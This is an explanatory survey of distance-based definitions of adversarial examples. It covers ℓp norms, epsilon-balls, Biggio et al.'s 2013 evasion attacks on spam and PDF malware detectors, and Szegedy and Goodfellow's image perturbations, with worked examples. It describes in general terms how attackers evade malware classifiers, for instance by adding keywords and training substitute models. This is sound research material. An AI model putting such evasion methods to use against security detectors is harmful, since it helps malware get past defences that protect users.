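# Distance-based definitions of adversarial examples, from Biggio et al. 2013 to the epsilon-ball

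## What a distance-based definition has to specify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gets it wrong. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), a neural network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after someone adds a faint layer of noise. People still see the same panda. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. It credits Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues with finding an effective way to compute such inputs in 2013.

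"Slightly" and "wrong" both need an exact meaning before anyone can count adversarial examples or prove that a classifier has none. A distance-based definition makes "slightly" exact by measuring how far the changed input is from the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no consistent definition in the literature and adopted a broad one that uses no distance, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. Most research has still used a distance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give as a reason that a precise limit on the attacker leads to measures of robustness that researchers can, in principle, compute.

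### Inputs, scores and labels

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, called features. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

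The classifier computes one or more scores from the list and uses them to assign a label. With two classes, +1 and −1, it needs only one score function, g, and assigns +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With ten classes, it computes ten scores and assigns the class with the highest score.

Two features are enough to show how this works. Take the score function

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

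The numbers 3 and 4 are the weights, and −5 is the bias. At the point (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the label is +1. At (0, 0) the score is −5, so the label is −1. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which here is the straight line through (−1, 2) and (0, 1.25). Points on one side of the line get the label +1, and points on the other side get −1. A neural network also computes weighted sums, but it passes them through non-linear functions, layer after layer, so its boundary can bend.

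In supervised learning, a training algorithm uses examples with known labels to adjust the classifier's weights and reduce a loss, a number that is large when the score indicates the wrong class. A common loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))), where y is the true label. From here on, the true label of (3, 1) is +1, so the loss there is about 0.0003. It would be slightly above 8 if the true label were −1. An attacker raises the loss by changing x while the weights stay fixed.

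Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers estimate it on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. A standard accuracy of 92% applies to inputs like those in the test set and doesn't measure how the classifier labels the points around them.

No dataset records labels for those surrounding points, such as the panda image with added noise. Petersen and Zech therefore assume a ground-truth classifier, a function that represents how a human would label any input. It returns 0 for inputs that belong to no relevant class, such as an image of pure noise. Referring to the "true label" of a changed input always assumes some such function, even when an author doesn't write it down.

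### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input x′ and the original x, taken number by number, so that x′ = x + δ. Calling δ small requires a metric, which is a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs. The distance must be zero between identical inputs, positive between different ones, and the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third input.

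Nearly all the distances in this field come from one family, the ℓp norms. A norm measures the length of a single list of numbers, and applying it to δ gives the distance between x and x′. For p of 1 or more the formula is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

Four members of the family matter here. For the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4) they come out as follows:

- ℓ1 sums the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
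- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest single change: 0.4.
- ℓ0 counts the features that changed at all: 2.

L0, the number of changed entries, is not a true norm, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out. Doubling every entry of a perturbation must double its norm, but it does not change the number of nonzero entries. L0 still satisfies the three conditions for a metric, so it can serve as a distance. Conventions differ on what to count. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 1 to the total, not 3.

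The ball of radius ε around x, or epsilon-ball, is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. It is round only under ℓ2. Around the point (3, 1) with ε = 1, the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ∞ ball is a square, with x₁ running from 2 to 4 and x₂ from 0 to 2. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners at (2, 1), (4, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The ℓ0 ball consists of the horizontal and vertical lines through the point, which extend forever unless the features have a limited range.

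In two dimensions the square and the disc are similar, since a corner of the square is only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc. In n dimensions a corner lies √n times ε from the centre, and for images √n is large. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that compares classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, using a budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and a separate budget of 0.5 under ℓ2. (Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps on that scale.) A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers in such an image by 8/255 meets the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the ℓ2 budget, while one that changes a single number by 0.5, half of its range, meets the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

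| Measure | Every number changed by 8/255 | One number changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The ℓ2 length in the first column is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74. This perturbation fits the ℓ∞ budget exactly but is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. The other fits the ℓ2 budget exactly but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a classifier that withstands every change in one may still fail in the other. With the ℓ2 budget, an attacker who changes all the numbers equally can move each by only 0.009, a little over two steps out of 255. An attacker who moves each changed number by the full eight steps can change 254 of the 3,072.

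A budget is also meaningless without the scale and size of the input. Switching one grey-scale pixel from black to white is a change of 1 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 255 if it runs from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 16.2 for a 299 × 299 colour image, which has 268,203 values.

### The four choices

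Carlini and colleagues give the general form behind most definitions. For a natural input x, a similarity metric D and a small limit ε, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. A definition of this form, or a variant of it, has to specify four things: the attacker's starting input, the distance metric, whether to cap the distance or minimize it, and what counts as success. Each choice is also an assumption about what a change to the input means.

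A distance-based definition has to specify the input from which distance is measured, but some attackers don't start from an existing input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who receives an input drawn at random from the data from one who may submit anything. Closeness to the original can matter for the first attacker, for instance if a person might compare the two inputs, but the second may have no original to compare against. For the second, they give the example of a disguise worn to fool a face-recognition system, where distance from the undisguised face would matter only if the defender had seen that face beforehand. Measuring from a given input x therefore assumes that the attacker has a reason to stay close to it. The definition must also specify whether x has to be correctly classified. If it doesn't, Carlini and Wagner note, an attacker who is free to pick the easiest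 wrong class needs no change on 20% of the inputs to a classifier with 80% accuracy.

The choice of distance rests on the assumption, which Carlini and colleagues state explicitly, that changes that are small under D leave the true class unchanged. Whether this holds depends on the task. For binary features, Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 as a more natural measure than ℓ∞. *IWA* (2021) combines ℓ0 with ℓ1 or ℓ2 to limit both the number of changes and their total size. For malware, the changed program must still do its damage, and the size of the edit may not matter. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, which changes nearly every pixel, and viewers will accept this because they can still watch the fight.

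For images, the norms stand in for human perception, and their users have never claimed a close fit. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, and declined to say which was best. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues defended ℓ2 by pointing out that engineers already used a closely related measure to compare image-compression methods. In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao also concedes that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are imperfect measures of perceptual similarity, and treats "robust" as meaningless until the norm and radius, among other things, are specified.

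With a distance in hand, one can put two different questions to a classifier. Rony and colleagues write them side by side. In slightly adapted notation, with f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns, y for the true label and L for the loss, they are:

minimum distance: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both problems, every number in x + δ must stay within its valid range. The fixed-budget problem is easier to solve numerically, because a perturbation that grows too large can simply be shrunk until it is back inside the ball. The minimum-distance problem requires x + δ to be misclassified, and no equally simple step restores that condition once it fails. The usual workaround is to minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a classification term, but the right weight is hard to guess. When Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and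 Wagner's attack on images of handwritten digits, the best weight varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images.

An attack within budget ε can succeed on an input exactly when the minimum distance for that input is at most ε. But the average minimum distance and the attack success rate at a fixed budget can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A has minimum distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0 on three test inputs, and classifier B has 0.6 on all three. The average is 0.83 for A and 0.6 for B, so A looks more robust. With a budget of 0.5, however, an attacker can fool A on two of the three inputs and B on none. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cites as an advantage of the average distance that it depends only on the classifier, not on an assumed attacker strength. But an average treats a distance of 0.4 as equally serious for every image, blurred or sharp. A fixed budget relies on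 the stronger assumption that every point inside the ball should keep the original's true label and that no point outside it matters. Croce and colleagues say they rely on budgets that earlier researchers chose with the aim of keeping the true label the same throughout the ball.

Finally, a definition has to specify what counts as success, which may be any error or a particular one. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection, a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Authors also disagree about which label the classifier's output should be compared with. NIST's wording requires only that the prediction change in the way the attacker wants, while Petersen and Zech require a correct prediction on x and a wrong one on x′. The two definitions agree as long as x and x′ have the same true label and the classifier is right on x.

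In the two-feature example, the starting input is (3, 1) with true label +1, and the classifier labels it correctly with a score of 8. An attacker who wants the label −1 has to bring that score below zero. Lowering x₁ by one unit reduces the score by 3, and lowering x₂ by one unit reduces it by 4. The choice of distance determines whether changing x₂ alone or changing both features counts as the smaller change.

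## Biggio et al. 2013: distance as the attacker's cost

When a spammer rewrites an email to get it past a filter, each change makes the email less effective at selling a product. Researchers working on spam filters in the 2000s therefore measured a change by its cost to the attacker.

In *Wild Patterns*, their history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) name *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) as the first work in the field. That paper treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each feature change has a cost, and the cost W(x, x′) of turning email x into email x′ is the sum of these. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost version of a spam email that the filter accepts, and uses it only if the cost is less than the gain from getting the spam through. Otherwise, the adversary sends the email unchanged.

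Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. Without tampering, it missed 94 of the spam messages. They then set the adversary's gain from a successful message at 20 and let it add words at a cost of 1 each, so it could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. It missed 477 when the cost was 0.1 per added character, and 408 when the cost was 1 for replacing a word with a synonym. A version of the filter that anticipated the added words missed only 93.

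Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, wrote the attacker's cost as a weighted distance. In slightly adapted notation, with x⁰ for the message that the spammer would most like to send, it is

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁⁰| + a₂|x₂ − x₂⁰| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ⁰|.

Each aᵢ is the amount that changing feature i by one unit adds to the attacker's cost. Removing the product's name, for example, should add more than removing most other words. When every aᵢ is 1, the cost is the ℓ1 distance.

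Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to unit cost. In the two-feature example g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, with both unit costs at 1, that feature is x₂. The score at (3, 1) is 8, so lowering x₂ by 2 brings it to zero at a cost of 2, while lowering x₁ alone would cost 8/3 ≈ 2.67. If the unit cost of x₂ is 2 instead and the classifier stays the same, the ratio for x₂ drops to 4/2 = 2, below the 3/1 = 3 for x₁, so the lowest-cost evasion changes x₁.

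A word is either present in an email or absent, so the spammer has to change several words. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and defined the attacker's cost as the number of words changed. A simulated spammer choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words had to change a median of 23 words to evade naive Bayes and 10 to evade a maximum-entropy model. The spammer did not know the filter's weights and had to learn about it by sending test messages, typically more than 100,000. The medians exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first feature that changed the label (16.3% for naive Bayes, 27.6% for maximum entropy).

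### A cap on the cost

In this early work the attacker minimises the cost of getting through. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, made the cost a limit and had the attacker minimise the classifier's score. The label +1 stands for malicious and −1 for legitimate, and x⁰ is now a malicious sample that the attacker wants the classifier to accept. The attacker's problem is:

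minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The attack succeeds if the resulting sample has a score below zero. An attacker who doesn't know g minimises an estimate of it, ĝ. To get ĝ, the attacker collects samples of the same kind, has the target classifier label them if possible, and trains a substitute classifier on them.

A sample with a score just below zero would evade the classifier, but the defender could catch it by moving the decision threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed that a sensible attacker would lower the score as far as the distance limit allows.

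In the two-feature example, let (3, 1) be the malicious sample and ℓ1 the distance, with d_max = 2.5. The allowed region is a diamond, and a linear score always reaches its minimum over a diamond at a corner:

| Corner | Change from (3, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1.5) | x₂ lowered by 2.5 | −2 |
| (0.5, 1) | x₁ lowered by 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (5.5, 1) | x₁ raised by 2.5 | 15.5 |
| (3, 3.5) | x₂ raised by 2.5 | 18 |

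The attacker therefore uses the whole budget on x₂, and the score falls from 8 to −2. Dividing the budget equally between the two features would lower it only to −0.75. Lowering x₂ by just 2.01 would move the sample barely past the boundary, to a score of −0.04. If the defender then lowered the threshold to −1, the filter would catch that sample but still accept the one at −2.

When the threshold is fixed and g is known, the extra confidence doesn't affect whether an attack exists, because that depends only on whether some point in the allowed region has a negative score. Confidence matters when the attacker is unsure of the threshold or of g. Biggio and Roli add that confident attacks are also more likely to work on models other than the one they were computed for. They call it a "misconception" that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, minimal changes are suited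 to studying how sensitive a classifier is, but a security test should assume that the attacker uses all the available room. Both kinds of attack remain in use, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

### What the application adds

Biggio and colleagues wrote that the choice of distance depends on the application and should reflect the effort or cost of manipulating a sample. For spam, they suggested limiting the number of words changed so that the message keeps its meaning. They raised d_max step by step and recorded how each classifier's performance fell, rather than estimating the budget of any real attacker.

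The application also determines which changes are possible, and a distance can't express this. In a PDF file, it is hard to remove an embedded object without corrupting the file, but easy to insert new objects by appending a new version of the document. If a detector counts keywords, the attacker can therefore raise the counts but not lower them. Biggio and colleagues wrote this as an extra constraint, x⁰ ≤ x, for every feature.

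Such constraints can matter more than the budget. Suppose neither feature in the running example can go below zero. The attacker can then lower x₂ only from 1 to 0, which brings the score to 4, and must use the remaining 1.5 on x₁. The best reachable point is (1.5, 0), with a score of −0.5 instead of −2. If the attacker can only increase features, no budget is large enough, because both weights are positive, so every permitted change raises the score.

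For a non-linear classifier, the attacker can't find the best point by comparing corners. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent instead. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest, returning to the edge of the allowed region if the step goes outside it, until the score stops improving. This can fail where there is almost no training data. Training has little influence on the score there, so the descent may get stuck at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. If the attacker is working with an estimate, ĝ, it is also least reliable where there are few samples.

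Their remedy was to add a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples. The attacker minimises

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

under the same distance limit. The sum runs over n samples xᵢ that the classifier labels legitimate. The function k is large when x is near xᵢ and shrinks towards zero with distance, at a rate set by h. Together they estimate how densely legitimate samples fill the space around x, and λ sets how much this density counts. In the PDF experiment k was e^(−d/h), with h = 10, λ = 500 and at most 50 legitimate files in the sum. With 50 files, one that differs from x by 5 keywords lowers F by 10 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 6.1, and one that differs by 50 keywords lowers it by only 0.07.

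The density term changes the attacker's route through the allowed region but not the region itself. The route is less direct, so reaching a given score may take more changes, but the attack is less likely to stall and more likely to end where the estimate is reliable.

### The digit and the PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. An SVM places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. A linear SVM's score has the same form as the one in the running example, but with 784 weights instead of two. The attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier and started from a 3 that the classifier labelled correctly.

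The ℓ1 distance was limited to 5000/255 ≈ 19.6, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to change all 784 by a little over six grey levels each. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, so 500 steps reached the limit. Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the classifier reliably classified the image as a 7, though the image only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

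The main experiment, on malware detection, used 500 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a public archive, and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues randomly split the files into halves for training and testing, five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file, each capped at 100. Since the attacker could only add keywords, the ℓ1 distance was the number added, and d_max ran from 0 to 50. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that each classifier flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed.

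Linear SVMs missed almost all of the malware after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the setting of their main training parameter. The attack on them was simple because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. The attacker kept adding the keyword that lowered the score most, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap, and then moved on to the next. SVMs with a curved boundary took somewhat more additions to evade. Limiting the attacker's knowledge hardly protected any of the classifiers. Attackers who had only 100 samples to train a substitute did almost as well as those who knew everything about the classifier.

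Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because of a weakness in the attack. The network's final score g came from a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the gradient of that function contains the factor g(1 − g). When a file is scored as almost certainly malicious, with g = 0.9999 for instance, this factor is about 0.0001. The gradient almost vanishes, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. Once Biggio and colleagues added the density term, which still has a usable slope in such flat areas, the attack evaded the networks far more often. The same term made the attack less effective against linear SVMs, because they have no flat areas and the detour only used up some of the allowed distance.

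The missed-malware rate at a given d_max is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve within that distance. The definition covers every point in the allowed region, but an experiment tests only the points its search reaches. Biggio and Roli give another case from the same year. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who also worked on the 2013 attack, reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a non-linear SVM, and they suspected that the non-linearity itself gave protection. They later used the gradient attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable too.

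### Effort, visibility and function

The distance in this definition stands for the attacker's effort, but it is a rough approximation in the PDF experiment, where every added keyword counts as 1 although a script can presumably insert fifty about as easily as one. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) observe that researchers largely abandoned explicit costs in favour of ℓp and other mathematical distances once adversarial examples for images became known. They argue for bringing costs back for tabular data such as financial records, where the features are of different kinds. Their cost function can be in dollars. It can also be asymmetric, and therefore not a metric, because raising a value may cost more than lowering it. They also let the budget vary with what the attacker stands to gain, which a single ε for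 every input can't represent. For example, if the whole transaction counts as gain, a fraudster who insists on a profit of at least $50 can spend up to $150 on disguising a $200 transaction and up to $1,950 on disguising a $2,000 one. *CaFA* (2025) keeps a distance for tabular data but standardises it, because the same numerical change can take very different effort in features with different ranges.

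Someone still has to choose the cost of each change. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, based these costs on time. A change that the operator of a phishing site can make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up web traffic, costs four. The attacker can only move features towards values typical of legitimate sites. They tested four kinds of classifier on a standard set of 11,055 websites, and all were nearly perfect on unmodified data. The median minimum cost of evasion was 2 for each classifier, and roughly 80% or more of the edits changed one of three low-cost features.

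Allagan and colleagues also state a limit that applies to any classifier. If at least half of the phishing sites it detects can evade it with one edit at the lowest price, the median cost can't exceed that price. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the definition of a median, but it shows how much of a robustness figure may come from the features and the price list rather than the model. The figure of 2 is also meaningful only relative to the price list, since doubling every price would double it.

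The 2013 problem does not require the change to be invisible. A PDF with 50 extra keywords is within the largest budget whether or not anyone could notice them, and the attacker only needs the file to open and the exploit to run. Kireev and colleagues doubt that invisibility even has a clear meaning for tabular data. They ask whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They also drop the requirement that the changed input keep its true class, because they consider any feasible change that achieves the attacker's goal within budget to be a threat.

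The exploit must still work after the attacker modifies the file, and the distance does not ensure that. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change under any ℓp norm but leaves the malware working. Deleting a single JavaScript tag is a tiny change but may break it. In the 2013 experiment, the add-only rule, rather than the distance, protected the exploit.

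Tong and colleagues measured how much this matters for defence. They took SL2013, a PDF detector with 6,087 yes-or-no features that record a file's structure, and attacked it with EvadeML, a program that edits real PDF files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. The detector withstood the attack on 16% of 100 test files. Retraining it on simulated attacks that changed the features directly, under a penalty based on ℓ2 distance, raised the figure to 62%. When they also prevented the simulated attacks from changing eight features that the malware needs to work, it rose to 87%. Retraining on EvadeML itself gave 96%, but that detector failed against several other attacks.

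Distance alone was enough for one of their other detectors, which was based on the content of files. Retraining it with the ℓ2 penalty and no protected features raised its robustness from 2% to 100%. Whether a distance can stand in for real attacks therefore depends on the set of features, and has to be tested with real files.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned these practical requirements into a definition. An attack on a real object has to use only the transformations available to the attacker, preserve the object's function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these conditions can change features that the attacker didn't intend to change. For example, adding one function call to a program may also require adding valid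 parameters and imported code. The real program then ends up at x + δ + η instead of x + δ, where η represents the side effects, so its distance from the original differs from what the attacker planned.

For software, Pierazzi and colleagues run tests to check that a modified program still works as before, or construct the change so that it must. For images, their survey of earlier attacks lists the ℓp limit itself as the safeguard against changing an image's true class. The attack on the handwritten 3 shows how weak that safeguard can be. Its only other constraint was that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which doesn't keep a 3 legible. Biggio and colleagues reported no human labels for the mixture of 3 and 7, but if people read it as a 7, the classifier is correct and the attack has changed the digit rather than fooled the classifier. The 2013 problem would still count this as a success,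 because it treats the original sample's class as fixed. Lowering d_max would not separate images that have become a 7 from images that only fool the classifier, because the image made without the density term looks much less like a 7 but, after 500 steps, is at exactly the same ℓ1 distance from the original.

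## Szegedy and Goodfellow: distance as visual similarity

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used distance to measure how much an image had changed, rather than an attacker's effort. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to find out which features of an image a neural network relies on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter its label. They expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

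The result was surprising because a tiny change to a picture doesn't normally alter what it shows, so one would assume that every image close enough to a correctly labelled one gets the same label. "Close" here means that the two images look alike, with ℓ2 distance as a proxy for visual similarity.

### The nearest image with another label

Let l be a wrong label chosen in advance. With δ for the perturbation, the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set is:

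minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1

The solution is the valid image closest to x that the classifier labels l, or one of them if several tie. The problem minimizes distance without setting an upper limit on it. The formula also omits the true label, so it doesn't ensure that the closest image still shows the same thing as x. Szegedy and colleagues judged that by looking at the images.

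To solve the problem approximately, they used the penalty method, which minimises a weighted sum of the distance and a loss that is large when the network favours a label other than l:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1

The number c sets the price of distance. In the two-feature example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, an attacker starting from (3, 1) wants the label −1, so the loss is log(1 + e^g). (The example has no limits on its features.) Under ℓ2 the best perturbation heads straight for the boundary, and c determines where it stops:

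| c | Distance moved | Score reached | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.38 | −3.89 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.88 | −1.39 | −1 |
| 2.4 | 1.62 | −0.08 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.41 | +1 |

When c, the weight on distance, is small, the perturbation goes farther past the boundary than it needs to, but when c is above 2.5, it doesn't reach the boundary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values and looks for the largest c that still produces the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the smallest c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's later formula. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best available 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

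The penalty method gives the exact answer for a convex loss, because every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search may end at an image that is not the nearest one. Any distance it finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum distance.

Szegedy and colleagues reported the per-pixel distance √(Σδᵢ²/n), the ℓ2 distance divided by √n. For six classifiers of MNIST digits, the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to 0% ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 grey levels out of 255. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two levels. Random noise had far less effect. Noise of size 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still labelled correctly. A classifier that required more distortion was not necessarily more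 accurate. The linear model with the 0.14 average mislabelled 20% of unmodified test digits, while the most accurate network, which averaged 0.065, mislabelled 1.54%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because better searches found shorter perturbations for the same networks. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of the image. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.039 with the penalty method and 0.030 with DeepFool, which was also at least 30 times as fast. Carlini and Wagner's attack later reduced the average ℓ2 distance on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, from DeepFool's 0.91 to 0.32. Changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 values by one grey level each gives a distance of 0.32.

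### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier needs no search. A perturbation changes its score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, where w is the list of weights. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how large that change can be:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖·‖q is the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. To bring the score to zero, the perturbation must change it by |g(x)|, so its length must be at least |g(x)|/‖w‖q. Some perturbation always achieves this exactly, which gives

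minimum distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖q.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula for every p from 1 to infinity, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. In the two-feature example, the score at (3, 1) is 8 and the weights are 3 and 4:

| Distance | Dual norm of the weights | Minimum distance | Nearest boundary point |
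|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight: 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length: 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of the weights: 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |

At each of these points the score is exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction produces the label −1. The smallest change under ℓ1 alters only x₂. Under ℓ2 it lowers both features in proportion to their weights, and under ℓ∞ it lowers both by the same amount. The ℓ1 distance of 2 is larger than the ℓ∞ distance of 1.14, but this doesn't make the classifier more robust under ℓ1, because the three rows measure the distance to the same boundary in different norms.

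DeepFool extends the formula to neural networks. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary that this approximation predicts, and repeats from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that the result is the nearest point with a different label.

### Minimum distance and maximum confidence

The dual norm also gives the lowest score that Biggio and colleagues' attacker can reach with a budget of ε. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that this score is g(x) − ε‖w‖q for a linear classifier and an input labelled +1. With ℓ1 and a budget of 2.5, it is 8 − 2.5 × 4 = −2, as before. The minimum-distance attacker changes the same feature in the same direction but stops after 2 units, when the score reaches zero. If the boundary is curved, the two attackers may also move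 in different directions, because the nearest crossing can lead into a region where the classifier only slightly favours the wrong class.

In Biggio and Roli's formulation for more than two classes, the maximum-confidence attack maximises the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the true class's score, while keeping the example within distance d_max of the original. They argue that minimally perturbed examples can offer guarantees only against an average level of perturbation.

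That criticism applies to a published average, but not to the full list of minimum distances. If the distances are exact, accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose minimum distance is larger than the budget. The list doesn't show how confident the classifier would be in the wrong label further inside the region.

Szegedy and colleagues' data support the earlier point that confident attacks carry over better to other models. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Minimal perturbations computed against one network made the other misclassify only 5.9% of test digits. Enlarging the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of size 0.1 gave 2.7%.

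Carlini and Wagner's attack combines the two aims. It minimises distance and can also require the chosen wrong class to beat every other class by a margin κ. In the two-feature example, requiring a score of −2 lengthens the ℓ2 perturbation from 1.6 to (8 + 2)/5 = 2.

### The precision argument

Szegedy and colleagues gave no particular reason to measure similarity with ℓ2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did give a reason for ℓ∞, and it concerns sensors:

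1. Sensors and file formats have limited precision. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range.
2. A classifier has no rational ground for treating two inputs differently if every number in one is within that precision of the matching number in the other.
3. When the classes are well separated, the classifier should therefore assign the same class to x and x + δ whenever ‖δ‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or the storage to discard.

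The argument gives both a norm and a radius. Precision limits each number separately, no matter how many change, so the norm is ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single number.

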